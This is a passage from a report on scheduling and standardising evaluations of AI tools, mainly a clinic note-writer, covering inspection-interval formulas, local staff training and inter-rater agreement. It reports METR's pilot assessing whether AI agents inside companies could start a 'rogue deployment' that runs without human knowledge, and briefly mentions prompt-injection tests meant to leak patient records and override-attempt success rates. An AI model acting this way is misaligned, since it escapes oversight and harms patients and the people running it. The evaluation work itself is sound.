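A longer interval reduces the cost of visits and raises the cost of faults. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−c/T² + rh/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(rh)).

Suppose a visit costs $20,000, the tool develops one fault every two years, and an unnoticed fault costs $240,000 a year, or $20,000 a month. The best interval between visits is then √(40,000/120,000) = 0.58 years, or about 7 months. If the tool develops two faults a year, the best interval is about 3.5 months.

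| Interval | Visits per year, cost | Unnoticed faults per year, cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $80,000 | $15,000 | $95,000 |
| 6 months | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| 7 months | $34,000 | $35,000 | $69,000 |
| 12 months | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 24 months | $10,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 |

The total cost changes little near the best interval, which helps because r and h are guesses. If the true cost of a fault is four times the estimate, the hub will visit half as often as it should, but the total will be only 25% above the minimum.

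Engineers have used this kind of calculation for decades. Kamins (1960), working at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied it to military equipment in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*. The clinic's version relies on several assumptions that may be wrong.

**Faults last until the next visit.** If doctors notice a fault themselves or the developer fixes it, the specialist can come less often.

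The best interval was calculated assuming that a visit finds every fault and that someone fixes it at once. If a visit instead finds each fault with probability q, the best interval becomes √(q/(2 − q)) times as long. With q at 80%, the clinic needs a visit every 5.7 months instead of every 6.9. This correction assumes that each visit is a fresh chance to find the fault. More frequent visits won't help with a fault that the specialist's test can't detect.

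**The costs of several faults add up.** In *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, Baker (1990) assumes instead that one failure stops the machine, so a second costs nothing extra. Under that assumption, the clinic's best interval is 7.7 months and the square-root rule is only an approximation. In *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, Leung (2005) explains that the rule works only when the interval is short compared with the usual time between failures. In Baker's example of very expensive inspections, the exact answer is 468 days, while the square-root rule gives 138.

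Adachi and Nishida (1983) point out in *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance* that equal intervals between inspections are best only when faults arise at a constant rate. In their example of a machine that fails more often as it ages, the second interval is little more than half as long as the first.

### Dividing a fixed number of visits

Visiting each clinic every seven months means 1.7 visits a year. If each visit takes two weeks, four evaluators at 80% utilisation can cover about 48 clinics. Covering all 400 would take about 33 evaluators. A small hub therefore often has to divide a fixed number of visits among its sites instead of visiting every site at its best interval.

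For each site, let v = r × h be the yearly harm its faults would cause if each lasted a full year. With n evenly spaced visits a year, unnoticed faults cause v/(2n) of harm, and one more visit reduces this by roughly v/(2n²). The hub should move visits between sites until an extra visit would reduce harm by the same amount at every site, which happens when n is proportional to √v.

Suppose the hub has twelve visits a year for three sites with values of 16, 4 and 1. The square roots are 4, 2 and 1, so the sites should get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the visits.

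| Way of dividing twelve visits | Site with v = 16 | Site with v = 4 | Site with v = 1 | Total cost of unnoticed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.63 |
| In proportion to v | 9.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.63 |
| In proportion to √v | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.04 |
| Nearest good whole numbers | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2.06 |

Dividing visits in direct proportion to risk is exactly as effective as ignoring risk, because it leaves the safer sites unvisited for too long. This is true for any number of sites and any values.

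If some visits cost more than others and the hub has a fixed budget, the number of visits to each clinic should be proportional to √(v/c), where c is the cost of a visit. A clinic that costs four times as much to visit would get half as many visits as an equally risky one nearby. Remote clinics may have the fewest people who could spot a fault, which would raise v and partly offset the reduction in visits. A hub that considers the result unfair can guarantee every clinic a minimum number of visits.

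### What local checks are worth

If a clinic's own staff catch three quarters of faults as soon as they arise, only a quarter are left for the specialist. The rate r then falls from 0.5 to 0.125 a year, and the best interval between visits doubles.

| Share of faults that local staff catch at once | Best interval | Yearly cost of visits and unnoticed faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | $69,000 |
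| Half | 9.8 months | $49,000 |
| Three quarters | 13.9 months | $35,000 |
| Nine tenths | 21.9 months | $22,000 |

At three quarters, the clinic saves about $35,000 a year, so local checks are worth doing if they cost less. At an assumed $60 an hour, the savings would pay for about 11 hours of staff time a week. The hub also gains, because the same four evaluators could cover twice as many clinics.

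This result depends on local staff catching harmful faults as often as trivial ones, which is doubtful. A nurse will quickly notice that the tool has stopped filling in the date, but might never notice that it sometimes leaves out a drug. If staff miss a quarter of faults, and those faults cause half of the harm, the best interval is only 9.8 months. Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI faults local staff catch, and that share probably depends a lot on their training.

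A hub could estimate the share from its own visits. At each visit, the specialist would record which faults the clinic had already reported, which were new, and how serious each was. After 20 or 30 visits the hub would have a rough figure, though it would be too optimistic if the staff and the specialist missed the same faults.

### Visits triggered by a change

Faults in AI tools probably cluster around updates, so it often makes sense to visit after an update instead of on a fixed date. Suppose the developer updates the note-writer twice a year and each update has a one in four chance of causing a fault, which still averages one fault every two years. If the specialist visits immediately after each update, the two visits cost $40,000 a year and almost no fault goes unnoticed. Visits at the best fixed interval cost $69,000 a year, including the harm from faults. Each month of delay after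 an update adds $10,000 a year, so visiting after updates loses its advantage if clinics have to wait about three months.

The advantage also depends on how often the developer updates the tool. If the developer released twelve updates a year, a visit for each would cost $240,000. The hub would do better to test each version centrally and send someone only when the results or the clinic's own checks look wrong. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases, to allow comparison with earlier versions, and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions.

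It also proposes a simple measure of change:

D = the share of cases for which the old and new versions choose a different outcome.

For the clinic, the outcomes might be "writes a full draft", "asks the doctor about a gap" and "declines to write". If 20 of 500 stored consultations have a different outcome after an update, D is 4%, and somebody should read those 20. Some of the changes may be improvements. The hub also has to check the content, because D would stay at zero if both versions wrote a full draft every time but the new one got the doses wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that consistently identifies the cases an update will make worse, so there is no obvious shortcut.

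Triggers can also come from the clinic, for example when it replaces its record system or doctors adopt a new use. But a hub that relies only on triggers will miss silent updates and slow decay. It can look for silent updates by rerunning a small fixed test every week, several times for each case. To catch slow decay, the clinic needs a deadline for the next visit even if nothing seems to have changed. The heart surgery model got worse over a decade, so there may have been no single event to prompt a check.

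Research in structural engineering gives some support to such simple rules. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reviews studies of when to inspect a single component. In those studies, inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the estimated chance of failure passed a fixed limit, cost about as much as following a much more elaborate optimal plan. But engineers usually have a decent estimate of how fast steel deteriorates, and evaluators have no comparable estimate for language models.

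### Rare disasters

Average cost is a poor guide to how often specialists should check for rare catastrophes. One fault might waste $240,000 of staff time a year. Another might have a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing several patients, at a total cost that someone estimates at $24 million. Both average $240,000 a year, so the formula gives the same interval between visits, even though the clinic can recover from wasted time and can't reverse a death at the next visit.

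The estimates are also much weaker for rare events. If nobody has seen the disaster happen, one expert might put the risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, and the best intervals based on those estimates would differ by a factor of ten. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a solution for when the failure probability is unknown, which limits the worst possible result instead of the average one.

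A hub could instead set a limit on the share of time a dangerous fault goes unnoticed. With one fault every two years and a visit every seven months, the clinic has an unnoticed fault about 13% of the time. A specialist would have to visit roughly every two weeks to reduce that to 1%. No small team could do this for many clinics, so a fault that could kill needs a safeguard that works every day, such as a pharmacist who checks every dose.

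### METR's periodic pilot

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has tried something like a scheduled inspection of AI developers. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to regularly assess each company as a whole instead of single models. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first assessment, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents that the companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

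Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR added its own tests and public sources, then wrote a private report for each company, followed by a public one about all four. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

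The case for periodic assessment here differs from the clinic's. Hobbhahn argues that a model could do harm inside the company before its release. METR wrote in June that, for these risks, assessing companies periodically looks much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. METR still does both, and published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release.

METR tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026, which would leave a gap of roughly eight months. It also expects that rogue deployments could become substantially harder to stop within months. If the risk is rising that fast, the intervals should get shorter, as in Adachi and Nishida's example of the ageing machine. But nobody has a credible figure for r or h here, so the formula can't be used to calculate how much shorter.

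The pilot also had limits that would remain under any schedule as long as participation is voluntary. METR says it did not design the exercise for robust accountability. Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR disclosed these omissions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

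Any of the four could also have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its information. A clinic manager who could quietly cancel a visit would be most tempted to do so when something had gone wrong.

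## How can local staff learn to evaluate without staying dependent on the centre?

Local staff can probably learn the routine part of an evaluation if the hub teaches them on real cases, keeps the tests simple and hands the work over in stages. The clinic also has to give them time for it. The evidence comes mainly from medicine, where specialists have coached distant colleagues for more than twenty years. The one AI case here concerns a team that built AI tools for others to take over, not one that evaluated them.

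### What happens when the hub is away

Suppose the hub's four evaluators are unavailable for a month, and in the second week the developer replaces the note-writer's language model and announces that accuracy has risen from 96.8% to 97.2%. If the clinic depends on the hub, nobody there can say whether that figure counts missing allergies as errors, and nobody notices that the drafts now leave out some patients' second medicine. When a doctor finally complains, the vendor replies that the product is working normally, and the clinic has no records to show otherwise.

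A site is dependent on the hub if its staff can't interpret a result, notice a fault or challenge a vendor without it. Clinic staff are using the hub sensibly, rather than depending on it, when they call a specialist about a difficult case but can describe the fault and limit the harm while they wait.

Local staff often stay dependent because the hub helps by doing the work for them. A specialist can grade this month's drafts in an afternoon, while teaching a nurse to grade them takes days and other clinics are waiting, so doing the job looks quicker every month. A funder who counts completed evaluations makes this worse, because teaching doesn't add to the total.

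Staff turnover can undo the training. If 20% of trained staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, 49% of clinics that trained one person will have no trained staff after three years. If each clinic trains two people, the figure is 24%, assuming one departure doesn't make the other more likely. Support from the hub can also end. The Health AI Partnership's pilot lasted 12 months, and a site that still needs help after that has to find it elsewhere.

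Buying more outside advice won't necessarily solve the problem. In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that an organisation needs related knowledge of its own to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, an ability they called absorptive capacity. They also argued that in a fast-moving field, an organisation that stops investing in this ability may find it very hard to catch up. Their evidence came from the research spending of American manufacturers, so the argument applies to a clinic only by analogy. But it fits the clinic that received a vendor's answers and needed someone on staff who knew enough to understand them and ask the next question.

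### How Project ECHO taught at a distance

The strongest evidence that specialists can teach such work remotely comes from hepatitis C care. Sanjeev Arora, a liver specialist at the University of New Mexico, started Project ECHO in 2003 because patients in remote areas had little access to specialists. Local clinicians join regular video sessions where they present their own cases, get advice from the specialists and each other, and hear short lectures. In ordinary telemedicine the specialist takes over the patient's care, but *Project ECHO*, an account of a related cervical cancer programme, explains that local clinicians in ECHO stay responsible for their patients and should need less help over time.

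Arora, Thornton and colleagues (2011), in *Outcomes of treatment for hepatitis C virus infection by primary care providers*, followed 407 patients with hepatitis C who had never been treated for it. The university's clinic treated 146 of them, and clinicians at 21 ECHO sites in rural areas and prisons treated the other 261.

| | University clinic | ECHO sites |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 146 | 261 |
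| Cured | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| Cured, among those with genotype 1 of the virus | 45.8% | 49.7% |
| Serious adverse events | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in cure rates runs from 9.2 percentage points worse at the ECHO sites to 10.7 points better. This rules out a far lower cure rate at the ECHO sites, but not a moderate difference in either direction. The groups were also not randomly assigned. Serious adverse events were half as common at the ECHO sites, perhaps because the university clinic had sicker patients, which would have made the local clinicians' task easier. And with about 12 patients per site, poor results at one site could easily go unnoticed in the average.

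This is still an impressive result for a hub, because local clinicians with specialist support did about as well as the specialists in a treatment that was then long and difficult. But the study only tested the clinicians with that support, so it doesn't show how the 21 sites would have done if the video sessions had stopped.

Results from a larger study hint at a less encouraging answer. The US Department of Veterans Affairs set up its own version of ECHO, and Beste, Glorioso and colleagues (2016), in *Telemedicine specialty support promotes hepatitis C treatment by primary care providers*, analysed the records of 38,753 patients at 152 sites. After statistical adjustment, patients whose doctor had attended at least one session started treatment at a 20% higher rate than other patients, though cure rates did not differ. The whole increase came from patients whose cases the doctor had discussed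 in a session, and the same doctors' other patients were no more likely to start treatment.

If the sessions had taught doctors to manage the disease alone, their other patients should have benefited too. A less worrying explanation is that doctors brought up patients who were already ready for treatment. Even among treated patients whose cases came up in a session, primary care staff started the medicine for only 21.4%, though this was far above the 2.5% among patients whose doctors had not taken part.

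A hub could run the same check on its own teaching. Suppose a clinic discusses its note-writer with the hub every month but has never discussed its appointment chatbot. If the staff find faults in the note-writer but never in the chatbot, they have probably learned about one product rather than how to evaluate.

### What later studies add

Project ECHO has spread much faster than the evidence for it. *Explaining the Diffusion of Project ECHO* (2025) reports that it has reached clinicians in nearly 200 countries. Yet only 15 of 52 studies of ECHO and similar programmes published between 2007 and 2018 reported patient outcomes, and none of those 15 assigned clinicians at random. The only randomised trial, on chronic pain, found that training improved neither clinicians' knowledge nor their sense of competence.

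More recent results are mostly favourable but have the same weakness:

- Tran, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Extension for Community Healthcare Outcomes Project*, studied 267,908 American patients with hepatitis C. For every 100 additional clinicians who attended a session, the odds that a patient received one of the newer antiviral drugs rose by 9%. The link was stronger in areas with few specialists.
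- In *Clinical Outcomes of Rural Patients with Diabetes Treated by ECHO-Trained Providers*, researchers found that patients' blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol improved, with results similar to those of specialists at an academic centre.
- A systematic review, *Telehealth-guided provider-to-provider communication to improve rural health* (2022), covered 97 studies of whether remote support between rural clinicians and their colleagues works. Patients did about equally well with and without it in several kinds of care, and clinicians' knowledge and confidence were similar or better. Many of the studies were small or had weak designs.

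Doing "about equally well" is good news compared with making a long journey to a specialist, but disappointing compared with having no specialist.

Clinicians usually choose whether to join ECHO training, which makes the favourable results hard to interpret. *Association of Project ECHO Training With Buprenorphine Prescribing by Primary Care Clinicians*, a study of training on opioid addiction in Minnesota, acknowledges this. Clinicians who joined may already have been keener to treat addiction. Those who had begun to prescribe more buprenorphine may also have found the sessions more relevant and attended more of them, so the extra sessions could appear to have caused the extra prescriptions.

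### Simplifying the task

Better drugs did more than better teaching to reduce hepatitis C patients' need for specialists. The old treatment lasted from 24 to more than 48 weeks, often had side effects and frequently failed. The new treatment is taken daily for 8 to 12 weeks and cures at least 95% of patients, according to *Hepatitis C elimination*.

The ASCEND study then gave clinicians three hours of training before they treated 600 patients with one of the new drugs. Nurse practitioners cured 89.3% of their patients, primary care doctors 86.9% and specialists 83.8%. NEJM Journal Watch points out that only 16 clinicians took part and that the researchers did not assign patients to them at random, so the results don't show that the nurses were better. But if the treatment had still needed a specialist's judgement, the nurses would presumably have done much worse.

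An evaluation hub has more control over its tests than Arora had over the drugs. It could teach a nurse enough statistics to choose a sample size, or supply a spreadsheet that picks 50 drafts at random and shows each one beside the recording. The spreadsheet would list five questions about each draft, such as whether it includes every medicine mentioned and whether the doses match. Building the spreadsheet would take a specialist longer than giving a lecture, but the next clinic could use it too.

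A simple test can give false confidence, though. Even a nurse who follows the five questions perfectly will miss errors that none of them covers. So the form should have a space for anything that looks strange, and somebody at the hub has to read the entries.

### Where AI evaluation is harder to teach

Arora's trainees could learn from their results because a blood test after treatment showed whether the virus was gone. A nurse who approves a draft may never find out that it omitted something important. Clinicians can also disagree about whether an omission matters, so even the specialist may not have a right answer to teach. The hub can partly address these problems by planting known errors in practice notes. That gives the nurse clear feedback, but only about the kinds of error the hub has already thought of.

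Evaluating AI tools also changes faster than treating hepatitis C did. Doctors used much the same drugs for years, so a lesson from one patient was useful for the next. An AI note-writer might get a new language model in March and start to suggest prescriptions in June. A nurse who had learned to compare its drafts with recordings would then need a different skill, judging whether a suggested drug is safe. Short, regular sessions on recent cases, as in ECHO, suit this work better than a course followed by a certificate, because the hub can teach staff about a new fault within days of finding it.

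ECHO's trainees were already doctors, nurses or other clinicians when they joined, so they only had to learn about one more disease. A clinic's local evaluator will usually know patients and paperwork but not software testing. Three hours would be enough to teach them how to use the spreadsheet, but hardly enough for them to learn when to distrust it.

### What the Regional Extension Centers left behind

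The United States has tried to build technical skill in thousands of medical practices before. A 2009 law paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and from 2010 the government also funded Regional Extension Centers to help small and rural practices that were falling behind. The centres offered training, technical and legal help, and advice on choosing a vendor and protecting privacy. Gulamali and colleagues report that by 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted all or part of an electronic record system, compared with 58% of other practices. They take this as evidence that money alone was not enough.

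The gap of 31 percentage points probably overstates the centres' effect. A practice that signs up for help with electronic records has often already decided to buy them. Suppose the centres had no effect, and 95% of keen practices and 50% of reluctant ones adopted records. The gap would still appear if 87% of participants and only 18% of non-participants were keen. Those shares are rather extreme, so some of the gap may well be due to the centres. The gap could also understate their effect, because they concentrated on practices that had more trouble adopting records.

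Gulamali and colleagues make a similar argument from telehealth, where the government also paid for regional support centres. The share of doctors whose practices could offer telehealth rose from 25.1% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2022. But the pandemic began during that period, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to pay for many more remote visits. It would be very difficult to work out how much of the rise came from the centres, and Gulamali and colleagues credit a combination of support, infrastructure and payment.

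Federal funding for the Regional Extension Centers was temporary. When it ended, some centres closed, while others became consultants or found new government contracts. It is much less clear what happened to the practices' skills, which the adoption figures don't measure. A practice that installed a record system still has it after the local centre closes, and the vendor will support it because the practice pays for the product. Evaluation training doesn't come with comparable support. If a clinic's only trained nurse leaves after the hub has closed, the vendor has little reason to teach the next nurse how to find faults in its product.

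A funder should judge whether a clinic has become independent by what happens after support ends, rather than by adoption. It could send someone back a year later to see whether the clinic still runs its monthly check and whether anybody has acted on the results.

### Link nurses and security champions

Hospitals and software companies have long used part-time local specialists. An infection-control link nurse works on an ordinary ward, gets extra training, watches how colleagues wash their hands or handle catheters, and calls the hospital's infection team about anything unusual. A security champion is a programmer who does much the same for security within a software team. Microsoft's Responsible AI Champs had a similar role.

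Some hospitals have reported better hand hygiene and fewer infections after introducing link nurses. These reports usually compare one hospital before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the result. The evidence on security champions is weaker and consists largely of companies' accounts of their own programmes. Both roles plausibly provide someone nearby who spots ordinary problems early and knows whom to call.

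They also tend to fail for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or rank. A link nurse with a full list of patients has no time to watch anyone wash their hands, and a champion whose team has to release a product on Friday will put off the security review. A junior nurse may see a senior surgeon skip a step and say nothing. In the clinic, the nurse who checks the note-writer might have to tell the medical director that she is signing its drafts without reading them.

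Protected time is the easier of these to fix. On the assumed figures for the note-writer, the savings from good local checks would easily cover half a day a week. That half-day should be in the rota, with a colleague to cover the nurse's patients, or it will be dropped in the first busy week.

The clinic could give the local evaluator the authority to suspend the tool for two working days without anyone's permission. The medical director could restart it after that, but would have to write down why. This way, the nurse doesn't have to win an argument with a superior before acting. A false alarm would mean two days of typing notes by hand, which is tolerable.

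### A handover problem in a Norwegian financial company

Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* how hard it can be to pass AI work to people who already have a full-time job. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they studied a Norwegian banking and insurance company with about 2,300 employees. They interviewed 15 people, attended ten meetings and spent ten days in the offices of each of two teams.

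A temporary team of seven was building an AI tool to read documents in insurance cases. A permanent team of about ten, which ran the existing case-handling software, was supposed to take over the tool but knew that it lacked skills. One member of the permanent team recalled trying to build an AI agent at an internal event and failing to tune it: "That's when we realized how dependent we are on the AI people".

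The project was full-time work for the temporary team but wasn't in the permanent team's plans. One permanent team member said they might get to spend 10% of their time on AI if they were lucky. Workshops were optional for the permanent team, and the two product managers were supposed to meet weekly but met about every other week. The temporary team sometimes had to stop work until the permanent team approved its code. In one case, adding an AI component to an application that advisers used every day caused disruptions they noticed, because the managers had talked but the programmers hadn't.

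The permanent team moved closer during the study, to the floor just below, but one member said it made no difference. Stray and colleagues conclude that the particular people who depend on each other have to sit together.

The two groups also disagreed about when a task was finished. Programmers tended to call it done when data moved through the system correctly, which was when data scientists began to ask whether the answers were good enough. A clinic's IT staff could easily make the programmers' mistake with the note-writer and report success because every draft had reached the right patient's record.

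Tools were also a problem. Data scientists wrote in the programming language Python, but the company's security and production standards covered only Java, so people had to rewrite finished work. A hub will have the same trouble if it hands over test software that the clinic's computers can't run or its IT manager won't allow.

The study covers one company, and the researchers gained access through a member of the temporary team, although they also interviewed the permanent team. Their data end before the planned handover, so they show strain during the preparation but not whether the handover succeeded. The practical lesson for a hub is to agree on hours, names and software with the clinic's manager before the first lesson, while the hub can still decline to start.

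### Handing over a monthly check

The table shows one way to hand over the clinic's monthly check of the note-writer to a nurse. The durations are assumptions, and no AI programme appears to have tested this sequence.

| Stage | What the nurse does | Specialist's time | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Follows a specialist through one complete check | 1.5 days | Explains to the clinic's manager what the result shows and what it leaves open |
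| Do it jointly | Grades the same drafts as the specialist, then compares answers | 3 days | Finds at least 18 of 20 planted serious errors among 80 notes, with no more than 6 false alarms |
| Do it under review | Runs the check alone and sends the report to the specialist first | 2 days | Writes two reports in a row whose conclusions the specialist would not change |
| Do it alone | Runs the check and reports directly to the manager | 1.5 days | Handles a month in which the hub answers only emergencies |

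The test uses 20 planted errors because a smaller test is easy to pass by luck. Someone who finds 95% of serious errors has a 92% chance of spotting at least 18 of the 20, while someone who finds only 70% has a 4% chance. With five errors and a pass mark of four, the weaker evaluator would pass 53% of the time. The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because a nurse who flagged every note would find all 20 errors. At ten minutes a note, the test takes about 13 hours, so a nurse would have to spread it over several sessions.

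The last test checks whether the nurse can act without the hub. With the manager's agreement, the hub adds a few faulty drafts to the month's sample, using copies that can't reach a patient's record, and then waits. The nurse should notice the fault, decide whether to suspend the tool, and write to the vendor with examples. If she waits for the hub to return, she needs more practice at the previous stage, even if she grades notes well.

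The handover takes eight days of specialist time. If the nurse then catches three quarters of faults as soon as they arise, the clinic needs about 0.9 specialist visits a year instead of 1.7. At ten working days a visit, that saves nearly nine days a year, so the specialists recover the time they spent teaching in about eleven months.

Turnover reduces the number of clinics the hub can cover. If 20% of trained nurses leave each year, replacing them takes an average of 1.6 specialist days per clinic per year. The hub's four evaluators could then cover about 81 clinics at 80% utilisation, down from 96 with no turnover but still far more than the 48 they could cover without local checks. If the hub took on 96 clinics without allowing for replacements, its utilisation would rise to about 95%, which is high enough to cause very long queues.

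A nurse who has reached the third stage could do part of this teaching. A colleague could start the first stage by watching her instead of the specialist. The hub should still run the test with the planted errors, because otherwise each nurse may pass on her own blind spots.

Passing once does not qualify someone permanently. If the note-writer starts to suggest prescriptions, the nurse should go back to joint work for that part of the check, even if she has run the old check alone for two years.

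### Work that should stay at the hub

For rare and difficult evaluations, staying dependent on the centre is probably better than training local staff. Suppose each clinic needs a test once every three years of whether an attacker could hide instructions in a patient's email and make the clinic's AI tools leak records. The test takes a specialist five days, and teaching someone at the clinic to do it takes the specialist 20. Training would start to save specialist time only after four tests, which would take 12 years. If 20% of staff leave each year, the average trained person stays for five years and would use the skill once or twice. A hub with 81 clinics would run the test 27 times a year, and its specialists would get better with practice.

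In medicine, specialists still do some of the work even where teaching has gone well. *Hepatitis C elimination* reports that it is effective for primary care staff to treat patients without advanced liver scarring while specialists take the more complex cases. The local clinician has to recognise the complex cases but doesn't have to know how to treat them.

Leaving work with the hub is risky because the hub might close, raise its prices or make a mistake that no clinic can question. Training every clinic in attack methods would guard against these risks, but it would be expensive. It would be cheaper for the hub to give each clinic its test files and past reports in a form another specialist could use, and to agree in advance on a second hub that would take over.

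The clinic would still need somebody who can ask the hub which attacks it tried, which version of the tool it tested and what it didn't have time to test. It would also need a plan for when something goes wrong and no specialist is free. If the tool writes notes, the plan can be to switch it off and have the doctors type their own until a specialist is available.

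## How can evaluations be kept to the same standard at every site?

A hub can make evaluations more consistent by giving every local evaluator the same known case to test, asking them to record their methods, and retraining those whose results are far off. It shouldn't aim for the same result everywhere, because some sites are riskier than others. The evidence on why results differ comes from AI evaluations, mostly three exercises in which government institutes tested the same models together, while the evidence on how to narrow the differences comes mainly from medical laboratories.

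### Three reasons for different results

Suppose two clinics check the same version of the note-writing tool in the same month. The first finds serious errors in 2% of its drafts and the second in 6%. If each clinic graded 50 drafts, that is one bad draft against three, which could easily be chance. If each graded 300, it is 6 against 18, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in 100 times.

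A gap that isn't chance can have three causes:

- **The evaluators differ.** The second clinic's nurse may count a missing vitamin as a serious error.
- **The methods differ.** The first clinic may have sampled only morning consultations, when no interpreters are working.
- **The sites differ.** The tool may really make more mistakes at the second clinic, perhaps because more of its patients speak through an interpreter.

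When an evaluation gives different results at two clinics, the cause may be a difference in evaluators or methods, which is a fault in the evaluation. It may also be a real difference between the clinics, which is a finding the second clinic needs to know about.

The clinics can start to separate these causes by exchanging drafts, if privacy rules allow. If the first nurse grades the second clinic's 300 drafts without seeing the earlier grades and finds serious errors in 5%, about one point of the four-point gap comes from the graders. Next, both clinics draw new samples by the same rule, and the first nurse grades them all. If the rates are 2% and 4%, about two points are probably a real difference between the clinics, and the remaining point came from the sampling.

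A hub that checks only final scores could make things worse. If it tells the second clinic to bring its 6% into line with the other sites, the clinic can comply most easily by overlooking errors.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two evaluators each grade the same 100 outputs as safe or unsafe.

| | Second evaluator: unsafe | Second evaluator: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: unsafe | 10 | 8 | 18 |
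| First evaluator: safe | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The two evaluators agree on 85 of the 100 outputs, but some of that agreement could be chance. Most outputs are safe, so two people who paid no attention and mostly ticked "safe" would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, a measure the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for chance agreement.

The first evaluator calls 18% of outputs unsafe and the second 17%. If they chose at random at those rates, both would say "unsafe" for 0.18 × 0.17 = 3.1% of outputs and both would say "safe" for 0.82 × 0.83 = 68.1%. They would therefore agree 71.1% of the time by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

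κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.850 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711) = 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the two evaluators flagged 25 outputs between them, but both flagged only 10 of those. If they worked at different clinics, a hub that saw only their totals, 18% and 17% unsafe, would probably conclude that they were grading in the same way.

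However, kappa depends on the mix of cases. If the same two people had agreed on 43 unsafe outputs and 42 safe ones, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would be 0.70. A hub should therefore compare evaluators on the same set of drafts, including many faulty and borderline ones. Kappa also doesn't show which evaluator is right, and two people who make the same mistakes can have a kappa of 1.

### Three exercises by government institutes

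In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

| Institute | School maths problems, correct | Reading questions, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
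| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The gap in maths was largely a mistake. The institutes shared their code and records and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software rules to pick out the final number. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's result rose by more than six points.

The gap in reading arose because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. Both approaches are reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker should try hard to get its best performance. The clinic needs to know how the tool performs with the instructions its doctors actually use. A common standard has to specify which of these questions the test is meant to answer.

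*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise from early 2025. Nine governments and institutions tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests, another language model (the "judge") graded the answers, and the participating institutes then graded them by hand.

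When an answer in English and its counterpart in another language got different grades, the cause was a difference in the answers more than 80% of the time, and the graders' judgement accounted for the rest. This is the best available figure on how much disagreement comes from the evaluators, and it is fairly encouraging. But the 80% includes translation faults as well as real differences between languages. In one Malay prompt, for example, the translator had turned "forge" into the more innocent "copy".

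Real differences between sites could be large. Attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An evaluator in Tokyo testing in Japanese and one in London testing in English could reach opposite verdicts on that model without either making a mistake.

A common test can also be wrong for a particular place. For one prompt, the free use of T. S. Eliot's poems counted as a breach of copyright. Canada's graders pointed out that his copyright had expired there in 2016, so an answer considered harmful elsewhere was harmless in Canada. A hub should let sites challenge such items instead of making every site apply them.

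The Japanese results also show how a high agreement rate can mislead. They can be used to compare the judge model with human graders on 400 answers from each tested model.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge model | 41 | 11 |
| Agreement on all 400 answers | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.62 | 0.52 |

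Agreement was higher for the second model, but the judge missed nearly two-thirds of that model's unacceptable answers. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. It never rejected an answer that humans found acceptable, so it could reasonably serve as a first filter, as long as a person also reads a sample of what it passes. The true agreement may have been lower than measured, because the human graders could see the judge's verdicts as they worked.

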